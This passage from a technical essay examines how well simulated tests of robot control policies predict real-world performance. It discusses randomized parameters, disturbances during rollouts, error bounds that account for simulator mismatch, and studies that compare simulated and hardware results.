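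Independent draws can also produce mismatched values. Packer and colleagues' acrobot task simulates a two-link pendulum, and its random version draws the links' length, mass and moment of inertia separately, each from 0.75 to 1.25. But if the mass is distributed along a link in the same proportions, the link's inertia grows with its mass times the square of its length. A link that is 25% longer and 25% heavier would then have 1.95 times the inertia, far outside the tested range. Their hopper task avoids this problem by varying the torso's density, which changes mass and inertia together.

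Stengel and Ryan note that the random-draw method works with correlated distributions as well as independent ones, and that the main challenge is to generate the draws properly. It is often simplest to draw the physical cause, such as the amount of cargo or fuel, and calculate the simulator's parameters from it.

### Disturbances during a rollout

Some perturbations, such as a heavy torso, last for the whole rollout, while others, such as a gust of wind, last for only part of it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, notes that earlier benchmarks usually set the conditions at the start of a rollout, so they don't show how a policy copes when conditions change partway through. Such changes matter particularly for policies that commit to several actions before observing again, because these policies respond late.

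Glossop and colleagues tested such changes on a cart that balances a pole. They disturbed the policy's observations, its actions or the pole itself, using random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or one of two repeating waves. The type of disturbance and where it was applied both affected performance. Even a very large impulse to the observations hardly affected policies from any of the four training methods, but an impulse to the actions or the pole caused a steep drop in score. PPO kept almost its full score with a lasting push of up to 5 newtons added to its actions. The two methods designed for robustness were not consistently better than the two ordinary ones.

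In these tests, every rollout began in the same state, and every impulse came two steps after the start and lasted two steps. A hopper may survive a push while standing but fall if the same push comes as it lands, so the timing of a disturbance should be randomized as well as its size. The score also divides each return by the number of steps completed, so a rollout that ends early is not penalized for the steps it missed.

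Lanier and colleagues combine fixed and changing conditions. They push the robot's torso with a new random force at every step, but keep the two parameters that determine how strong the forces tend to be fixed for the whole rollout. A tester can then plot the return against the typical strength of the forces, just as they could for mass or friction.

### Fixing the ranges in advance

A researcher who tries several perturbation ranges can usually find one that makes a favorite method look good. Herremans and colleagues perturbed torso mass and friction on the hopper as Pinto and colleagues had, citing this risk of cherry-picking. Borrowed ranges make papers comparable, but they carry over whatever was arbitrary in the original choice.

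A test also becomes less reliable with reuse. *X2Real* cites audits that found gradual overfitting to established robot benchmarks. Overfitting can begin within a single paper. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) chooses a setting for its method by comparing average returns at different friction values, so those results cannot also serve as a held-out test of the tuned method.

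Before seeing any returns, a team testing its own robot should write down the limits, the reason for each limit, any links between parameters, and the rule for unsolvable simulators. If every policy then passes, it is reasonable to widen the range as long as the team draws new simulators and reports both results, because the result over the original range still answers the team's original question.

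## What simulated failures say about real ones

Extra rollouts reduce sampling error but not errors in the simulator. If a hopper policy never fails in a test, running it in 8,000 simulators instead of 800 lowers the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability from 0.37% to 0.04%. But if real floors are softer than any simulated floor, the larger test is no better at revealing that difference.

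A simple limit shows how much that error matters. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$d = \max_A \big|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\big|$$

Failure is one such event, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

If the simulated failure probability is 1% and $d = 0.05$, the real failure probability could be as high as 6%. These two numbers alone don't give a tighter bound, because the only difference in reality might be that 5% of all outcomes are failures instead of successes. The distance $d$ includes errors in the physics as well as errors in the perturbation distribution, such as too few heavy torsos.

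This limit matters most for reliable policies. If a customer requires a failure probability below 0.1%, $d$ has to be below 0.001. The team needs real rollouts to estimate $d$, because more simulations can't reveal it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes thousands of real rollouts, which is enough to measure the real failure probability directly.

### Bounds that allow for simulator error

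Vincent and colleagues work out what happens to their bounds when the simulator is wrong. They count only harmful differences. In terms of returns, they assume that the real share of results below any score exceeds the simulated share by at most $s$:

$$F_{\text{real}}(x) \le F_{\text{sim}}(x) + s \quad\text{for every } x$$

Suppose a team uses the lowest return from 59 simulators as a 95% lower bound on the 5th percentile. If $s$ is 0.04, the real share of results below any score may be four percentage points higher than the simulated share. The bound is then guaranteed for real robots only if it is at or below the simulated 1st percentile. The chance that the lowest of 59 returns is that low is $1 - 0.99^{59}$, so the confidence level drops from 95% to 45%. Restoring 95% confidence takes 299 simulators. If $s$ may be 0.05 or more, no number of simulators is enough.

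The bounds on the mean and CVaR have a margin $h$ for sampling error, and a shift uses up part of it. For shifts somewhat smaller than $h$, the guaranteed confidence level becomes

$$1 - e^{-2n(h-s)^2}$$

A shift of 0.02 between simulation and reality lowers the confidence level of a 95% bound to 81% if the bound comes from 250 simulators, and to 50% if it comes from 1,000. Using more simulators makes the margin smaller, which leaves less room for simulator error.

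A team that can state a plausible $s$ can widen the bounds in advance. It adds $s$ to the bound on the failure probability, replaces the percentile level $\alpha$ with $\alpha - s$, and replaces $h$ with $h + s$ for the mean and CVaR. The next table shows the widened bounds for policy A from the toy example. It assumes a worst possible return of 0 and unlimited simulators, so that only simulator error remains.

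| Measure | Simulated | Guaranteed if $s$ is 0.04 | Guaranteed if $s$ is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 5% | at most 9% | at most 11% |
| Mean | 95 | 91 | 89 |
| 10th percentile | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 10% | 50 | 10 | 0 |

CVaR falls much more than the mean, because a shift of four percentage points can replace 40% of the worst tenth of results with the worst possible return. If that return were −1,000, the guaranteed CVaR would be −390. The 10th percentile stays the same until the shift exceeds five points, then drops sharply.

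In a test on the simulated ant, Vincent and colleagues changed how widely the starting positions varied. The widened failure bounds kept their intended confidence level whenever the shift was within the stated tolerance. However, they used a second simulator in place of the real world, and they acknowledge that choosing $s$ for a real robot may be difficult.

One way to measure a simulator's error is to start the robot and the simulator in the same state, give both the same commands, and record how far apart they end up. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) takes the largest discrepancy over many random trials. As with the lowest return, 299 trials give 95% confidence that at most 1% of further trials would show a larger discrepancy. But this error in motion doesn't translate directly into a failure rate, because an error of a centimeter may be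 harmless on a flat floor but cause a fall on stairs.

A simulator that predicts motion more accurately does not necessarily produce better policies either. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned 18 copies of a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state. All 18 predicted the test physics more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed. The final tests took place in a conventional physics simulator, so they don't directly show how the policies would perform on hardware.

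### Simulated and real scores for the same policies

The most direct evidence comes from running the same policies in simulation and on hardware. Most recent studies of this kind test robot arms that move objects on a table, and they vary scenes and objects more than masses and frictions.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos. They ran each of four general-purpose policies 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. With only four policies, unrelated scores would reach 0.9 about 5% of the time in any one scene, so the agreement across all six is more convincing than any single figure. The agreement also depended on first training the policies briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations. On LIBERO, a widely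 used benchmark that does not copy real scenes, nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although some did badly on the real robot.

A simulator can get success rates wrong and still rank policies correctly. In *DREAM* (2026), which also reconstructs real workspaces, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in almost every case, but the comparisons between policies came out the same. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that generates the robot's camera images, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard.

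*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found weaker agreement. It compared five policies on nine tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Each real success rate was estimated from about 45 rollouts, so the real ranking is uncertain.

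The same study also checked whether the perturbations that hurt a policy in simulation hurt it in reality. For each policy, the least damaging kind of perturbation scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

| Where tested | Appearance | Wording of instructions | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
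| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout first, although unfamiliar objects do more damage on the real robot. REALM results would lead them to the right problem, unfamiliar objects. Checking whether a simulator matches the real robot in this way takes far fewer real rollouts than measuring a rare failure, because a team only has to find out which perturbations do the most harm.

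For walking robots, the closest thing to a test of the lower tail comes from Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They trained policies in one simulator and scored them in another, on seven terrains with altered friction, payload, delay and sensor noise. For each movement goal, the score averages only the lowest half of the results. They then ran the policies on a real four-legged robot:

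| Policy | Simulated score | Survived a sideways pull | Survived on smooth stairs | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and in real tests under pulls, and on stairs the two rankings differ only in the order of CTS and HIM. The simulated scores are much worse at predicting how often each policy fails. CTS scores only 14% below the new method but survived the stairs about a fifth as often.

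None of these studies compares a simulated 5th percentile or CVaR with a measured real one. The usual number of real rollouts is too small for this comparison. With 20 rollouts, the 5th percentile depends entirely on the worst result.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Other studies compare individual failures in simulation and reality instead of averages. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested perturbations in simulation and then on a physical robot that had to stay within bounds. Of the perturbations that made the physical robot fail, 67% had also caused failures in simulation, while the other 28 perturbations had not.

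Simulators also cause some failures themselves. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) looked for errors in how a simulator handles contact between objects. Over 2,060 episodes of robot-arm tasks, the policy failed 190 times, and 52 of those failures contained such an error. If the errors caused all 52, removing them would lower the failure rate from 9.2% to 6.7%. The errors appeared in 27% of the failures but only 1.5% of the successes, so they affect the tail of the return distribution much more than the average.

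Some real failures have causes that the simulator leaves out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared ordinary training on random simulators with a method that adds disturbances to the joint torques. In a simulated test of altered conditions, success dropped by 4.6% for the ordinary policies and 1.3% for those trained with torque disturbances. Both kinds walked about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, the ordinary policy fell with every training seed, while the other stayed up with every seed. The simulated test ranked the two methods correctly, but its results gave no sign that the ordinary policy would always fall on a soft surface.

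Adjusting the simulator to match recordings from the robot, the obvious remedy, can fail for the same reason. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a two-legged robot whose policy could not walk backward on hardware at all, so there were no valid recordings of backward walking. No parameter setting reproduced the falls in simulation, and policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way. Adding recordings of the falls did not solve the problem, because falls are chaotic and hard to reproduce.

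The worst figures come from *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024), which predicted failures of a robot arm and a small race car. A predictor based on simulation alone was 11% accurate for one and 36% for the other. Adding a few real demonstrations raised these figures to 89% and 100%. The study looked specifically for failures caused by the gap between simulation and reality, so simulation alone is probably more accurate than this on average.

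### Choosing a policy after training has leveled off

Training often reaches a point where the average reward only fluctuates, leaving a team with many saved policies that have similar scores. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) tested whether simulation can identify the best of them for a real humanoid. They ranked 13 policies from two training runs by how well the robot stepped in place.

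The training reward had a negative rank correlation with the real ranking. A separate simulator set up to match the laboratory had a slightly higher correlation than tests in which a trained attacker pushed the robot, but both correlations were below 0.25.

Khor and Weng propose a pessimistic score. Let $q(s)$ be the share of simulated time that the robot spends in state $s$, and $\psi(s)$ the reward there. An adversary replaces $q$ with the distribution $\rho$ that gives the lowest average reward:

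$$\min_\rho \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

This resembles the dual form of CVaR, but it limits the total reweighting instead of the increase in any one probability. The new score ranked the 13 policies at least as well as the other measures did at every $k$ tried, and its rank correlation reached 0.55 at $k = 2.5$. A random ranking would do that well about 3% of the time. Khor and Weng identified the best $k$ from the real results, which a team choosing its first policy would not have.

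In another test, the robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs under each of five policies, and the simulation imitated these obstacles by pushing its feet and ankles. With a reward that covered several aspects of walking, the simulated and real rankings of the policies were identical. With a reward for stability alone, the rank correlation was −0.3, and the pessimistic score raised it to as much as 0.9. The choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of simulator, although five policies is a very small sample.

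The paper also states a theorem that the pessimistic score ranks policies at least as well as the plain simulated average, but policies A and B are a counterexample. If the simulator is exactly right, the plain average correctly ranks A (95) above B (93). With $k = 2.5$, the adversary can raise A's share of failures from 5% to about 39%, which lowers A's score to about 61, while B stays at 93. The proof wrongly compares upper bounds on two errors as if they were the errors themselves, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

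A simulator built for the specific task may make this choice easier. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tracked arm policies through training. One toy-packing policy's success peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot.

### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few real ones

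Teams can also measure the simulator's bias on a few cases and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The team draws $M$ scenes at random, simulates all of them, and runs a random $n$ of them on the real robot as well. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate of the real mean is

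$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

where the second sum covers only the $n$ paired scenes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 of those scenes, which the team also sets up for real, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot. The corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is. Adding simulated scenes reduces its variance, but not below the variance of the average difference between the $n$ paired real and simulated scores. If real and simulated scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, this minimum is $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for real rollouts alone, so simulation helps only when $r$ is above 0.5.

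Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level. One had learned to pick up only a tomato, and the other was a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 5 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy | 4 | 0.59 | over 20% |
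| General policy | 3 | −0.05 | none |

The bottom two rows differ only in whether they include a fourth, harder starting position. Much of the 0.59 correlation therefore seems to come from that one position being hard both in simulation and on the real robot. Among the three easier positions, the simulated results did not predict where the robot would do better.

The guarantee assumes that the scores have known limits, that all the scenes come from the distribution of interest, and that the real trials are chosen from those scenes at random. The experiments met the last condition only approximately. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate online library. If the library objects are easier to grasp, the correction will not remove that difference.

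Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed much further when it tracks reality closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) estimates driving performance with a related method, control variates, which scales the simulated correction according to the correlation. At intersections, where the correlation exceeded 0.9, 138 paired drives gave as narrow an interval for the distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real drives alone. Badithela and colleagues warn that such intervals can be too narrow, because the method estimates its variance from a small sample. In their simulated checks, adding simulated data made the intervals contain the true value less often.

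These experiments estimate means, but a failure probability is also a mean, of a score that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. SureSim's formula can therefore correct a simulated failure rate. If "failure" means a return below $x$, it can correct one point of the return distribution. For rare failures, though, it saves almost nothing. The real failure probability satisfies

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + P(\text{real failure where the simulation succeeded})$$

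and showing that the last term is below 1% takes 299 paired trials without a missed failure. A policy that got through 299 real trials without any failure would pass the ordinary 1% test with no help from simulation.

### When a simulated tail is useful

Some engineers regard simulated tails as useful even when the probabilities are wrong, because they expose weaknesses and help to compare policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a generated video showed a robot that was told to quickly grab a red block touching a person's hand on the way. When the safety scenarios were recreated in the real world, the robot behaved unsafely as the simulator had predicted. Industrial users in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) found that simulated failures resembled those of their real robots,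 though one still wanted to repeat the tests on hardware. Half of the users rated the scenarios harder than their usual manual tests.

The opposing view is that most real failures have causes the simulators don't model, such as the gym mat, so a policy that gets good returns even in its worst simulated runs may be no safer in reality. EPOpt's policy did work with torso masses it had not trained on, but only in simulation.

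Which view is right depends largely on how common the simulated failures are. Suppose one policy fails in 5% of simulators and another in 1%, and unmodeled causes make each fail in a further 2% of real rollouts. The real rates are about 7% and 3%, so comparing the simulated tails identifies the better policy even though both simulated rates are too low. After more training, the simulated rates might be 0.1% and 0.02%. If unmodeled causes now add 2% for the first policy and 3% for the second, the real rates are about 2.1% and 3%, and the same comparison favors the worse policy. These numbers are invented, but the same reversal can happen whenever training removes most of the failures that a simulator can represent.

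Rerunning simulated failures on the robot shows which are real weaknesses and which are errors in the simulator. Random hardware trials in the robot's intended surroundings can reveal failures that the simulator misses. The team needs to keep the two sets of results separate. Sixty random trials without a failure would put the real failure probability below 4.9% at 95% confidence, regardless of the simulator's errors.
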